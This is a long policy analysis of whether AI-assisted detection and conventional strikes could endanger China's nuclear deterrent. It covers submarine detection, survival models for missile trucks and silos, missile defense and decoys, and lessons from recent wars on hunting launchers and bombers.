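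However, Chris Buckley, the New York Times's chief China correspondent, consulted experts and former US officials as well as reading the studies for the newspaper's report, according to Stanciuc. One of them, the former State Department analyst Gerald C. Brown, said that Beijing sees AI making its missiles' survival much harder. Brown is an American interpreting Chinese opinion, but Sun Chenghao's comment to the newspaper supports his view. Stanciuc's summary does not include the number of studies that disagreed, and a newspaper has more reason to report a new fear than continued confidence.

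Alarm is probably widespread among Chinese experts who write about AI and nuclear weapons. The evidence does not show that most PLA officers share this alarm, and it shows even less about what Rocket Force officers think. An expert who fears for "the ability to retaliate" does not necessarily believe that conventional weapons could disarm China, because many of the articles also cover cyberattack, missile defense and nuclear first strikes.

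### Official statements

China has not published a strategy for military AI, as Puranen and Kukkola note, although Russia's defense ministry adopted a concept for it in 2022. China's national AI plan of 2017 mentions national defense only in general terms. According to Saalman, the plan's only nuclear reference is to the security of nuclear power.

The government issued white papers on national security in May 2025 and on arms control that November. In both, it repeats its no-first-use pledge and promises to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires. In the November paper, it also says it is building a "lean and effective" nuclear force with better early warning, command and control, missile penetration and rapid response, and lists survivability among its aims.

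This wording is mostly old, so it may not be a response to the threat from AI. As Su and Yuan point out, China's 2015 defense white paper stressed the same four capabilities. That was two years before the Pentagon began Project Maven. A government worried about US missile defenses and ordinary precision weapons would have good reason to use the same wording again.

The November paper discusses AI in terms of human control, requiring that people bear ultimate responsibility for military AI and keep "relevant weapon systems" under their control. Saalman reports no passage in either paper on whether AI makes China's missiles easier to find, or on whether China would treat an AI-guided conventional attack on them differently from other conventional attacks.

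Earlier statements leave the same gap. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China opposed using the technology to undermine its sovereignty and territorial security, which Su and Yuan think may be a red line. That wording could apply equally to an attack on nuclear forces or to drones over Taiwan. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement would not rule out a conventional attack on China's launchers in which a person ordered every strike. A year later, in the white paper, China went back to the broader phrase "relevant weapon systems", which does not mention nuclear weapons.

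Translation is a smaller problem. The English version of the 2015 defense white paper used "smart" for the Chinese word meaning "intelligentized", and the official English text of the November paper introduces the term "human primacy". A foreign reader tracking when China began to write officially about AI in war could miss the 2015 reference or read too much into the November one.

The Chinese government has made no official statement on whether AI threatens its nuclear forces, but it may have reached a conclusion and kept it secret, as it reportedly did with how it would respond to a conventional attack on those forces. Saying publicly that AI had put the missiles at risk would weaken deterrence, and saying that they were safe might encourage the United States to look harder for them.

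## Could AI make China's missile submarines easier to find?

China's six missile submarines depend on concealment, because an ordinary torpedo can sink one. AI therefore threatens them mainly by helping an enemy find and follow them.

### How navies find submarines

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies search mostly with sound. In passive sonar, underwater microphones called hydrophones pick up the noise of a submarine's pumps, gears and propeller, and the crew can't tell that anyone is listening. In active sonar, a ship or buoy sends out a pulse and detects the echo. Sound travels about 1.5 km a second in seawater, so an echo that returns after 20 seconds came from an object 15 km away. The submarine's crew can also hear the pulse, so they know that someone is hunting them.

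Other methods work only at close range. A magnetometer can measure the slight distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. But the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth, and an aircraft has to fly low and almost directly overhead to pick it up. Radar can detect a raised periscope and sometimes the faint traces that a shallow submarine leaves on the surface.

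Navies save effort by watching places that submarines have to pass. To reach the open Pacific, Chinese submarines have to go through passages such as the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, or the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. Chinascope describes both as dense with sensors. The United States and its allies sometimes try to track Chinese submarines in important narrow passages with ships, P-8 patrol aircraft and sensors, according to military attachés and analysts cited in *China submarine missile test reveals progress and persistent nuclear challenges*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

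### What AI adds

A hydrophone picks up waves, whales and freighters as well as submarines. Submarine machinery tends to hum at steady pitches, which show up as faint lines on a chart of frequency against time. Software can look for these lines in data from hundreds of hydrophones at once. In deep open water, sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a program that could recognize a signal 6 decibels weaker would double a hydrophone's range, provided the sound reached the hydrophone at all.

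AI can also combine sensor data and direct the search. Jia and Wang describe a US Navy exercise in October 2017 in which floating sonar buoys sent their signals to an MQ-9 drone, which relayed them to a ground station. An AI program turned the signals into a search plan, which the station sent back to the drone. Jia and Wang thought such a system could patrol continuously and cover a wider area than crewed aircraft.

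Once a sensor has found a submarine, an uncrewed underwater vehicle could try to follow it. According to Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, AI lets these vehicles change course in response to currents and water temperature, reorder their tasks, and compress their data to send the most valuable intelligence first. Compression would help because a submerged vehicle can barely communicate, and it may lose the submarine when it comes up to use its radio. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) considers an AI-enabled "transparent" ocean unlikely because undersea communication is so difficult.

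Underwater vehicles would also have trouble keeping up with a submarine. By Horowitz's figures, the Orca, the largest US underwater vehicle, moves at 15 km/h and has a range of 12,000 km, enough for about a month at that speed. A submarine that sped up to 35 km/h would be 20 km ahead after an hour, but it would also be louder, so another vehicle or an aircraft farther along its path might detect it. Following one submarine for weeks would therefore probably take several vehicles.

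### Noisy boats in protected waters

CSIS calls China's Type 094 submarine "two magnitudes noisier" than its US and Russian counterparts. If that means 100 times the sound power, the difference is 20 decibels, and in deep open water a hydrophone could detect the boat from ten times as far away. Most software could not increase detection range by nearly that much.

The evidence that the Type 094 is noisy is old, though. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, also judges it to be noisy, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the institute's assessment relies on a 2009 US Navy report. Four of the six boats are the improved Type 094A, and no public measurement shows how much quieter they are.

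Chinese naval writers seem worried about detection even without AI. Brookes, the US Navy's intelligence director, says in *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (2026) that PLA academics see a high risk that US surveillance will detect Chinese submarines as they leave port. Horowitz says the Chinese navy's internal documents describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to this surveillance.

China has responded by keeping the submarines in "bastions", areas near the coast where its own ships and aircraft can drive away forces hunting them. That makes the range of the JL-3 missile critical. Erickson (2026) cites estimates of more than 9,000 km from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and roughly 10,000 km from the Pentagon. The missile can reach parts of the continental United States from Chinese coastal waters, but CSIS says it can't reach most of the country from the bastions.

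| Target | From waters near Hainan | From the Bohai Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Anchorage | 8,800 km | 6,300 km |
| Honolulu | 9,500 km | 7,900 km |
| Seattle | 11,100 km | 8,600 km |
| Los Angeles | 12,300 km | 9,900 km |
| Washington, DC | 13,600 km | 11,200 km |

China's missile submarines operate from Hainan, an island in the South China Sea, and the London institute believes they stay in that sea. It is their safest deep water, but a missile with a range of 10,000 km fired from there could hit only Alaska and Hawaii, not Seattle or the rest of the continental United States. To threaten the West Coast, a submarine would have to leave through the Luzon Strait or go north toward the Bohai, much of which is so shallow that a large submarine could hardly submerge.

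### The missile test of July 2026

On July 6, 2026, a Chinese missile submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. China had not publicly announced such a test since 1982, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 10, 2026*. Naval News' *China’s Pacific SLBM Test Signals Shift Toward Continuous At-Sea Deterrence* reports that the missile flew about 7,300 km from the South China Sea. Étienne Marcuz, a French analyst, told Naval News that China probably wanted to show it could retaliate from its bastions.

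Pacific Forum's *China's submarine-launched missile test* (2026) reports that China identified neither the submarine nor the missile used in the test, and that a PLA post showed pictures of the JL-2 and JL-3 side by side. Kristensen and colleagues believe the missile was a JL-2. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military expert, thought it was the one displayed at China's September 2025 parade, which would make it a JL-3 (Guo and Liang (2026), *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*).

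In October, the state news agency Xinhua wrote that China's nuclear submarines had reached their third generation and had successfully test-fired a strategic missile. *China reveals advanced nuclear sub was used to test-fire missile* (2026) took this to mean that a third-generation boat had fired it. That boat would be a new type, since the Type 094 is second-generation. But Xinhua may have been listing two separate achievements. Alex Luck, an Australian naval analyst, had told Naval News in July that there was no sign China had launched a Type 096, its next missile submarine.

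The test showed that a Chinese crew can fire a missile from near home and hit a distant area of ocean. It is not publicly known whether an American submarine was following the boat at the time. A missile fired the same distance from near Hainan would fall almost 4,000 km short of Seattle.

### Watching a strait and searching a sea

If each underwater vehicle can detect a submarine within a distance *r*, the number needed to watch a strait of width *W*, and the number needed to cover a sea of area *A*, are roughly

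$$n_{\text{strait}} = \frac{W}{2r} \qquad n_{\text{sea}} = \frac{A}{\pi r^2}$$

The Luzon Strait is about 250 km wide, and the South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometers.

| Detection distance | Vehicles to watch the strait | Vehicles to cover the sea |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 25 | 45,000 |
| 10 km | 13 | 11,000 |
| 50 km | 3 | 450 |

If AI doubled the detection distance from 5 km to 10 km, covering the sea would still take 11,000 vehicles. The last row shows the result for a boat 100 times as loud. A real operation would need more vehicles in every case, because their detection circles would have to overlap and some vehicles would always be traveling or under repair.

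The attacker could also keep its vehicles moving. An Orca that detects submarines within 5 km sweeps a strip 10 km wide and covers 3,600 square kilometers a day. A hundred of them could cover about a tenth of the South China Sea daily, but a submarine could move back into water they had already searched. If they searched at random, they would have about a 64 percent chance of detecting a given submarine at least once in ten days, and they would still have to follow it after detecting it.

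The US Navy is far from having such a fleet. Science and Technology Daily reports that a US squadron received an Orca, XLE-1, in November 2024. The navy has more than 30 other types of underwater vehicle, but most are much smaller, so they have less battery power and can carry only a short row of hydrophones.

### The Chinese disagreement

Some Chinese analysts think AI will let underwater vehicles detect, track and attack missile submarines, according to China Brief. The vehicles are cheap enough to deploy in large numbers at narrow passages. A vehicle that identified a submarine could follow it and keep it out of certain areas.

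In that passage, China is the country deploying the vehicles. China Brief takes the worry about China's own submarines from a December 2024 article by an expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing. The expert wrote that researchers were studying the problem because China has fewer missile submarines than other nuclear powers and all of China's perform worse. The claim about numbers is only partly right, since China has far fewer than the United States or Russia but more than Britain or France, which have four each.

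The analysts' method would work for the United States too, and submarines are easier to track when there are few of them. CSIS says that China keeps one boat on patrol at a time. If the United States had a 50 percent chance of tracking any given boat, then half the time it would be tracking China's entire submarine force at sea. With four boats on patrol, it would be tracking all of them only about 6 percent of the time, assuming its chances of tracking each were independent.

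Jia and Wang, who doubt that AI weakens nuclear deterrence, reply that underwater vehicles are limited in number and would struggle to find and sink every missile submarine at sea. The area calculation strongly supports their argument, at least for submarines that roam the open ocean as American ones do.

Chinese boats, by contrast, leave from one island and patrol one sea, so an American vehicle could wait near their base. If the line to watch outside the harbor were 20 km long, two vehicles with a 5 km detection distance could cover it. But they would have to survive close to Chinese ships and aircraft. Brookes says China is also building a network of seabed sensors, buoys and underwater vehicles to detect foreign submarines, and it might detect American vehicles too.

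Watching the Luzon Strait would work only against submarines that pass through it. A Type 094 that stays in the South China Sea never comes near the vehicles, but its missiles can't reach the continental United States from there. If it leaves through the strait to get within range, it crosses an area that a few dozen vehicles might be able to watch. The Type 096 might not need to make that trip. Brookes expects it to enter service in the late 2020s or the 2030s and to carry a new missile, the JL-4, that can reach much of the United States from protected waters.

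Jia and Wang also quote a 2019 warning by the Chinese arms control scholars Zhao Tong and Li Bin that such underwater vehicles might start a nuclear crisis by accident. The vehicles threaten China's attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, as much as its missile submarines. In a conventional war, the United States might use them only against the attack submarines, and China might conclude that its nuclear deterrent was the target even if the vehicles never found a missile submarine. If China then responded forcefully, Washington could see that as a provocation and escalate in turn.

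### Simulations and sea trials

In August 2025, engineers at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute described an AI system that combines data from sonar buoys and hydrophones with measurements of water temperature and salinity. In a simulation, it located its target in about 95 percent of cases, even when the submarine zigzagged or released decoys, according to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025).

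A simulated ocean contains only the currents, noises and tricks that its programmers put into it. DW also doesn't report a false-alarm rate, so the system might often send aircraft to investigate whales or other false contacts. Paul Schmitt, a naval warfare expert affiliated with the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful, but that a fully networked AI system seemed optimistic for now.

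Horowitz cites a report that a Chinese team had developed and tested a drone carrying a quantum magnetometer, which is more sensitive than older types. The report predicted that the device could make detection faster and more accurate, but Horowitz does not mention any submarine it has found. Covering an area such as the Taiwan Strait with these sensors would take a huge network.

China's larger plan, called Transparent Ocean, would use AI to merge data from the seabed, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites. Horowitz describes it as still in research and prototyping. The 2017 American exercise took place at sea, but the target was part of the exercise, not a crew hiding in waters that China defends.

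Most of this published work is Chinese and aims to find American submarines. It is therefore weak evidence about the danger to China's submarines, which depends on American sensors and on how loud the Type 094A is. The US Navy does not publish how often it tracks Chinese missile submarines, with or without AI. If it already tracks them often, China may not know, and AI may add little to the danger.

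## How many Chinese missiles would survive, according to the models?

The simplest model of a disarming attack needs only three numbers. If China has *N* launchers, the number that survive on average is

$$S = N(1 - dk)$$

where *d* is the chance that the attacker finds a launcher and keeps track of it until a weapon arrives, and *k* is the chance that the weapon then destroys it. AI can raise *d* by speeding up the search.

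Suppose China has 100 launchers and *k* is 80 percent. If the attacker finds half of the launchers, 60 survive. If better software lets it find 90 percent, only 28 survive, even though the weapons are no better.

Finding 90 percent would be hard, because *d* includes tracking. *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (Li and Wu, 2024) describes designs from around 2000 for a network of about twenty radar satellites. Each satellite could follow a missile truck for a little over ten minutes before handing it to the next. Tracking a truck throughout a cruise missile's 68-minute flight might require six handovers. If each handover worked 95 percent of the time, the attacker would still be tracking only 74 percent of the trucks when its missiles arrived.

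Even 28 surviving launchers would be more than the number of Chinese missiles that could reach the continental United States in the mid-1990s. Destroying all 100 launchers would be far harder. Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would have only about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all (0.99^100). To raise that to 90 percent, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance against each launcher.

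These figures assume independent failures. Suppose instead that the targeting system works almost perfectly in nine attacks out of ten, with a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher. In the tenth attack, a shared flaw, such as a type of decoy the software can't recognize, lowers the chance to 90.9 percent. The average is still 99 percent, but the results are very different:

| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
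|---|---|---|
| Average number of survivors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none survive | 37% | 81% |
| Chance that nine or more survive | Less than one in a million | About one in 20 |

The attacker can't calculate these odds in advance, because it doesn't know how often its system has a flaw of this kind.

### Wu's model

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University used a simplified nuclear exchange model to estimate how many weapons China's actual forces could still fire back after a first strike. Wu modeled hypothetical attacks by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and concluded that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" and remained so.

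The results for mobile missiles depend on their alert level when the attack begins. In peacetime the launchers sit in garrisons at known locations. Wu assumes that in a crisis they would disperse to underground sites. According to CSIS, this dispersal gives US sensors several opportunities to detect them. With three independent opportunities and a 30 percent chance of detection at each, the attacker would detect about 66 percent of the launchers at least once. If AI raised the chance at each opportunity to 50 percent, that share would rise to about 88 percent.

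Wu concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low, whereas by Western standards a country that can't be sure of retaliating has a weak deterrent. The Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, a summary of a seminar Wu gave at Harvard, attributes the low standard to Chinese nuclear thinking, which emphasizes the taboo against using nuclear weapons and puts political control ahead of survivability. Keeping warheads in central storage, for example, makes an unauthorized launch less likely but leaves fewer missiles ready to fire.

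China's behavior in the 1980s fits this account. According to Zhang, Chinese leaders judged their force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and then stopped making more weapons and the material for them. Judging by Wu's model, this ability was quite uncertain. Wu thinks the leaders accepted the uncertainty, which would show that their standard was low. If they instead overestimated their forces, their decision to stop would not show this.

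Wu had argued earlier, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, that uncertainty deters an attack only if there is enough of it. An attacker with a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would still face about a 10 percent chance of retaliation. That risk would probably deter an attack in peacetime, but perhaps not in a crisis.

### The CSIS estimates for 2025 and 2035

CSIS updated Wu's calculations for China's missiles in 2025 and for a larger force that China might have in 2035. In both cases the United States strikes first with nuclear weapons.

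| Chinese missiles | 2025 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| In silos | None expected to survive | 2 or 3 at most |
| On trucks, in peacetime | Very few survive | Very few, unless China changes how it disperses them |
| On trucks, on high alert | More than in peacetime | At most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

The silo figures are plausible. *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder 2024) estimates that the 90-kiloton W76-1, probably the most common warhead in the US nuclear war plan, has an 89 percent chance of destroying a missile in a Chinese silo. Two warheads aimed at each of China's 343 silos would leave about four missiles, or about 14 if one warhead in ten failed. The larger W88 would leave almost none.

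CSIS is not entirely consistent about how many silo missiles would be ready in 2035. Its main text considers a case in which China has loaded all the new silos with missiles that already carry warheads, but a note to its chart says that only half carry warheads in peacetime. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because doubling the number of survivors would still leave only four to six.

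A more important assumption is that the missiles are still in their silos when the attack arrives. China is probably adopting early-warning counterstrike, which means launching after it detects an attack but before the attack lands, as Cheng (2025) expects in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*. CSIS agrees that a mature version, with better warning systems, would make the silos much more useful for retaliation.

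The estimate that 22 trucks would survive depends on very good detection. Even if China had only today's 132 intercontinental missile trucks, the United States would have to destroy 110 of them, or five in six, to leave 22. If it had a 95 percent chance of destroying each truck it found, it would have to find about 88 percent of them. CSIS assumes a larger Chinese force, so the United States would have to find an even greater share. CSIS took its detection probabilities from Wu's study and made its estimate conditional on US surveillance continuing to improve. It also assumed that Chinese planners are cautious about how many of their warheads will work. The estimate is therefore a better guide to what might worry Beijing than to how many trucks would survive.

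CSIS doesn't conclude that the United States should try such an attack. Each surviving warhead would yield 425 kilotons, and 30 of them would devastate American cities. The United States would also have to keep perhaps half of its deployed warheads in reserve to deter Russia, and CSIS calculates that attacking China would use up too many of the rest. American planners would need conventional missiles to make up the difference.

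### If the attack were only conventional

Wu's and CSIS's estimates don't apply directly to a conventional attack. A conventional warhead has to land much closer than a nuclear one to destroy a moving truck, so *k* would be much lower.

The table starts from a case in which the United States still finds 88 percent of China's 132 trucks but has only a 30 percent chance of destroying each one it finds. It then shows what would happen if the United States improved its detection or its weapons.

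| | Trucks found | Chance of destroying a truck once found | Trucks surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | 88% | 95% | 22 |
| Conventional attack | 88% | 30% | 97 |
| Conventional attack, perfect detection | 100% | 30% | 92 |
| Conventional attack, better weapons | 88% | 70% | 51 |

With perfect detection, the attacker would destroy only five more trucks. Once it could find most of the launchers, AI would help more by updating missiles in flight and guiding them onto moving trucks than by improving the search further. Even with the better weapons in the last row, China would still have 51 trucks, more than twice as many as after the nuclear attack.

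Trapping launchers in their tunnels might be enough if the attacker needed only a few hours, but the attacker would have to strike the entrances repeatedly to keep them trapped for weeks.

A conventional war also gives the attacker more time than a nuclear first strike, which has to destroy most of China's missiles at once. A conventional campaign could wear them down gradually, without any single day's losses looking like a disarming attack. If US forces destroyed 2 percent of the remaining trucks each day, about 72 of the 132 would be left after 30 days. At 5 percent a day, about 28 would be left, not many more than after the nuclear strike in CSIS's model.

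China would see this happening, though, and could hide its trucks better, attack the American sensors or threaten to use nuclear weapons. In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu (2021) examined the risk that China would fire its nuclear weapons to avoid losing them, as well as the risks of unauthorized or accidental launches and of strikes meant to limit damage. After considering how well China's forces and command system would survive, Wu judged it extremely unlikely that a major conventional war would inadvertently become nuclear.

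Wu's two conclusions are compatible. China's ability to retaliate could be uncertain after a massive nuclear strike but secure after the limited losses of a conventional war. But Wu's confidence about conventional war depended on both sides taking precautions and showing restraint. A deliberate American campaign against Chinese missile trucks would not meet that condition.

### Conventional weapons against silos

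Silos don't move, so the success of a conventional attack on them depends mainly on *k*. Some of the best published estimates come from Snyder, who studied two US cruise missiles: the Tomahawk, launched from ships and submarines, and the JASSM, launched from aircraft.

Snyder shows that the three-meter limit, which comes from scaling down a nuclear blast, is too strict for a weapon that buries itself in the ground before exploding. The missile hangs inside the silo on a system that absorbs shocks, so the main danger to it is sideways shaking. If the ground moves too violently, the missile hits its surroundings and breaks, even when the silo's lid stays closed and its walls hold.

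Snyder worked out how violently a nuclear explosion would have to shake the ground to destroy the missile, and then how close a buried conventional explosion would have to be to match it. The measure used for the comparison is

$$\sqrt{\text{peak acceleration} \times \text{peak displacement}}$$

averaged along the silo's depth. A nuclear explosion moves the ground farther, while a conventional one jolts it faster, so looking at only one of the two would be misleading.

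For a silo able to withstand about 100 times normal air pressure, a Tomahawk exploding 7 meters underground could be almost 6 meters from the outer wall and still destroy the missile. The silo's radius is 3 meters, so the Tomahawk has to land within about 9 meters of the center. A JASSM carries less explosive and has to land within 6 meters. The US government puts the circular error probable of its precision weapons at under 3 meters. At exactly 3 meters, the Tomahawk would succeed 99.8 percent of the time and the JASSM 92 percent, rates similar to those of nuclear warheads.

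Snyder tried less favorable assumptions, including an error of four meters and a silo that responds less to the shorter shock of a conventional explosion. The Tomahawk's success rate then fell to 80 percent and the JASSM's to 59 percent. The next table applies these results to two missiles aimed at each of China's 343 silos, assuming for now that all the missiles have enough range.

| Missile | Success rate | Silos surviving if every missile arrives | If defenses stop a quarter | If defenses stop half |
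|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk, main estimate | 99.8% | 0 | 22 | 86 |
| Tomahawk, lowest estimate | 80% | 14 | 55 | 123 |
| JASSM, main estimate | 92% | 2 | 33 | 100 |
| JASSM, lowest estimate | 59% | 58 | 107 | 170 |

Air defenses could therefore matter more than uncertainty about the missiles' power. Snyder doesn't estimate how many cruise missiles would get through, but notes that a large attack would be easier to detect than a small one. The missiles' accuracy without GPS is also uncertain.

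China could also put a cage, wires or a layer of soil over the lid, which might slow a missile trying to pierce it. But the area in which a Tomahawk would be lethal is about eight times as large as the lid, so the attacker could aim for the ground beside it, and China would have to protect that ground too. China might also have built the silos stronger than Snyder assumed. Against US silos, which are narrower and can withstand about a third more pressure, the JASSM's success rate is only 74 percent.

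Range is a bigger problem. The latest Tomahawk can fly 1,600 km and the extended-range version of the JASSM 1,000 km. Snyder thinks that is enough to reach Chinese silos from plausible launch points, while CSIS thinks it is not enough for the fields deep inside the country. Both can be right, because Yulin is much closer to the coast than Hami and Yumen. To have any chance of reaching Hami or Yumen, a ship would have to sail almost up to the Chinese coast, and a bomber would have to fly hundreds of kilometers inland. If neither was possible, the 230 silos at those two fields would survive, however accurate the missiles were.

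Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, might reach the silos. In *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, Sanchez (2025) studied gliders that a rocket carries to high speed and releases. Sanchez found that they could destroy silos about as effectively as nuclear ballistic missiles if they were as accurate as the US military intends. Snyder is more doubtful, because a hypersonic weapon that landed near a silo would need as much explosive as a cruise missile to be as lethal. A direct hit might destroy the silo with less, so Sanchez and Snyder disagree mostly about accuracy. Nobody outside government can settle that until test results are public.

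In *Masters of the Air*, Plesch and Galileo (2024) find compelling, though not conclusive, evidence that US and allied conventional forces together could threaten Chinese and Russian nuclear forces. That seems a fair description of the threat to any single Chinese silo that a missile can reach, but the evidence is much weaker for an attack on all the silos at once.

The number of silos also matters more in a conventional attack. Li and Wu argue that the survivability of China's weapons isn't sensitive to the size of either arsenal, since the United States has so many more warheads than China, and that American intelligence matters more. That is reasonable for a nuclear strike, but an attacker using conventional missiles could run out. At two missiles per silo, every 100 silos China adds would require another 200 missiles, even if some were empty.

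### How many survivors are enough?

Destroying China's missiles on the ground is the first part of what American strategists call damage limitation. The United States would then use missile defenses to try to intercept any missiles China fired back (Glaser and Fetter 2016).

The current US system has 44 to 64 interceptors, mostly in Alaska and California, which are meant to hit warheads in space. The US government says they are for North Korean missiles. Li and Wu calculate that if the defense fired four at each incoming warhead, 64 interceptors could engage only 16 warheads. Whether that threatens China's deterrent depends on how many warheads China could launch after an attack, rather than on its full stockpile of 620. Wu (2015) made the same point when China's arsenal was smaller, warning that even a small US system could neutralize China's deterrent.

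China can use decoys to improve its warheads' odds of getting past missile defenses. A light balloon shaped like a warhead follows the same path through space as a real one, and a missile can carry many of them. If the defense can't tell which objects are warheads, it has to fire at all of them.

The next table shows how many warheads would have to survive for ten to land in the United States. The figures are based on each interceptor having a 50 percent chance of hitting its target, so four fired at the same object have about a 94 percent chance of stopping it. The 400-interceptor system is hypothetical.

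| US defenses | Survivors needed without decoys | Survivors needed with three convincing decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 64 interceptors | 25 | 14 |
| 400 interceptors | 104 | 34 |

CSIS estimates that fewer than 30 Chinese warheads would survive in 2035. That would be enough for China's retaliation to succeed against 64 interceptors, but not against 400, even with decoys. Without decoys, only about two warheads would land against 400 interceptors. Missile defense can therefore make a conventional attack more threatening, because the attack doesn't have to destroy as many weapons for China's retaliation to fail.

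Much depends on whether the decoys work. China can save money by making only the front of a decoy resemble a warhead, because most US radars would see it from the front. Li and Wu explain that the radar of THAAD, an American missile defense system in South Korea, would see Chinese warheads from behind, where cheap decoys might look different from real warheads. China could disguise the back too, but that would cost more.

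The interceptors also have trouble using the radars' data. A radar measures distance well, while an interceptor's infrared sensor is better at measuring side-to-side position. When both view the objects from the same direction, the radar data may show that the warhead is the nearer of two objects, but the interceptor may be unable to determine which object is nearer. A radar planned for Hawaii would have viewed the objects from the side, making it easier to match the two sets of measurements, but the program ran into difficulties.

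US missile defenses mostly face north, so a warhead launched from a submarine in the South Pacific would be more likely to get through them, if the submarine could get there.

Golden Dome, which President Trump announced in 2025, is a plan for a much larger missile shield that would include interceptors in orbit. CSIS notes that a 30-warhead attack would be among the "limited" attacks that supporters of stronger missile defenses want future systems to stop. China has condemned Golden Dome as an attempt to gain "absolute security".

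New interceptors would not necessarily increase the number of surviving missiles China needs to deter an attack. CSIS suggests that the United States could build short-range defenses that protect only its own missile silos. These would do little to stop Chinese retaliation against cities.

Li and Wu point out that US policymakers rejected an earlier design that might have worried China less. That design would have hit missiles while their engines were still burning, which could work against a small country like North Korea but not against missiles launched from deep inside China. Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors would not have that limit.

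Beijing has trouble judging how far the United States will expand its missile defenses. Zhao (2020) writes that China can't tell whether the United States has limited them out of goodwill or because larger ones were too expensive or too difficult. Washington refuses to accept limits on missile defense, and Wu wrote in 2015 that the unpredictable future of US defenses worried China even if the existing system worked poorly. Missiles and silos last for decades, so China has to decide how many it needs before it knows how well Golden Dome will work.

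## What have recent wars shown about hunting launchers and bombers?

No country has tried to disarm a nuclear power with conventional weapons. The closest evidence comes from the hunt for Iraqi missile trucks in 1991, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, and two campaigns against Iran's missile launchers, in June 2025 and in 2026.

### Iraq's Scud launchers, 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. US-led coalition aircraft hunted for the launchers, and their crews reported hitting about 100. According to a later Department of Defense account, the Gulf War Air Power Survey concluded that most, and possibly all, of these targets were decoys, other vehicles or objects that resembled Scuds.

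Aircrews had trouble finding Iraqi launchers even when a launch revealed their position. They saw 42 launches but could locate the target well enough to drop a weapon in only eight cases, according to an extract from the survey published by PBS. The survey attributed this to the aircraft's sensors, which had very little chance of detecting a launcher even within a fairly small area. An attacker hunting nuclear missiles would have to do better, because it would need to find the launchers before they fired.

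Many analysts have taken the failure of the Scud hunt, which did not involve AI, as proof that mobile missiles are safe. According to CSIS's summary, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in 2014 that the hunt is a poor guide to an attack on nuclear forces, because the intelligence and the stakes would be very different. The Defense Department's account supports them on the stakes. Leaders in Washington worried about the Scuds' political effects, but most senior air commanders saw little military threat in them, and the general in charge of the air campaign called the Scud "a lousy weapon."

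A government that feared nuclear missiles would prepare for years to hunt them. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green describe how the United States did so during and after the Cold War, developing ways to track submarines and mobile missiles. They conclude that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. A scholarly review published by ISSF goes too far when it infers from this that a lack of intelligence is no longer an obstacle to a disarming first strike. The United States never had to track Soviet launchers while their crews dispersed for a real war, or destroy them.

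### Russia's bombers, June 2025

Ukraine's security service spent 18 months preparing Operation Spider Web. It hid small attack drones in cargo trucks, moved the trucks close to Russian air bases, and launched the drones from there on June 1, 2025.

Ukraine claimed to have hit about 40 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers. CSIS repeats this number and cites experts who think the attack may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's working strategic bombers. US officials estimated at the time that the drones had hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten.

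According to Ukraine's security service, AI guided some of the drones after they lost their radio link. The bombers were parked in the open at known bases, so the Ukrainians did not need AI to find them.

China's 20 H-6N bombers are the part of its nuclear force most exposed to an attack like this, but they carry only about 20 of its 620 warheads. Radars and missile trucks parked in garrison could also be vulnerable. Drones launched from a nearby truck would avoid the long flight through defended airspace, but they could not break open a silo or reach a launcher deep in a tunnel.

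A covert attack also becomes riskier as the number of targets grows. Suppose the attacker needed 30 teams to cover China's missile garrisons, and each had a 95 percent chance of staying hidden until the attack. The chance that all 30 would stay hidden is about 21 percent (0.95^30), and if China discovered one team, it could send launchers out of garrisons all over the country.

Russia did not respond to Spider Web with nuclear weapons, although Ukraine had hit aircraft built to carry them. This gives some support to the minority of Chinese experts who worried in 2014 that an attacker might gamble on a conventional strike going unanswered. But losing some bombers did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, because it still had its missiles and submarines. An attack on most of China's missiles would threaten China's ability to retaliate.

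### Iran's launchers, June 2025

Less than two weeks after Spider Web, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program and missile force. Israel claims it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and stopped a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in later waves, according to CSIS.

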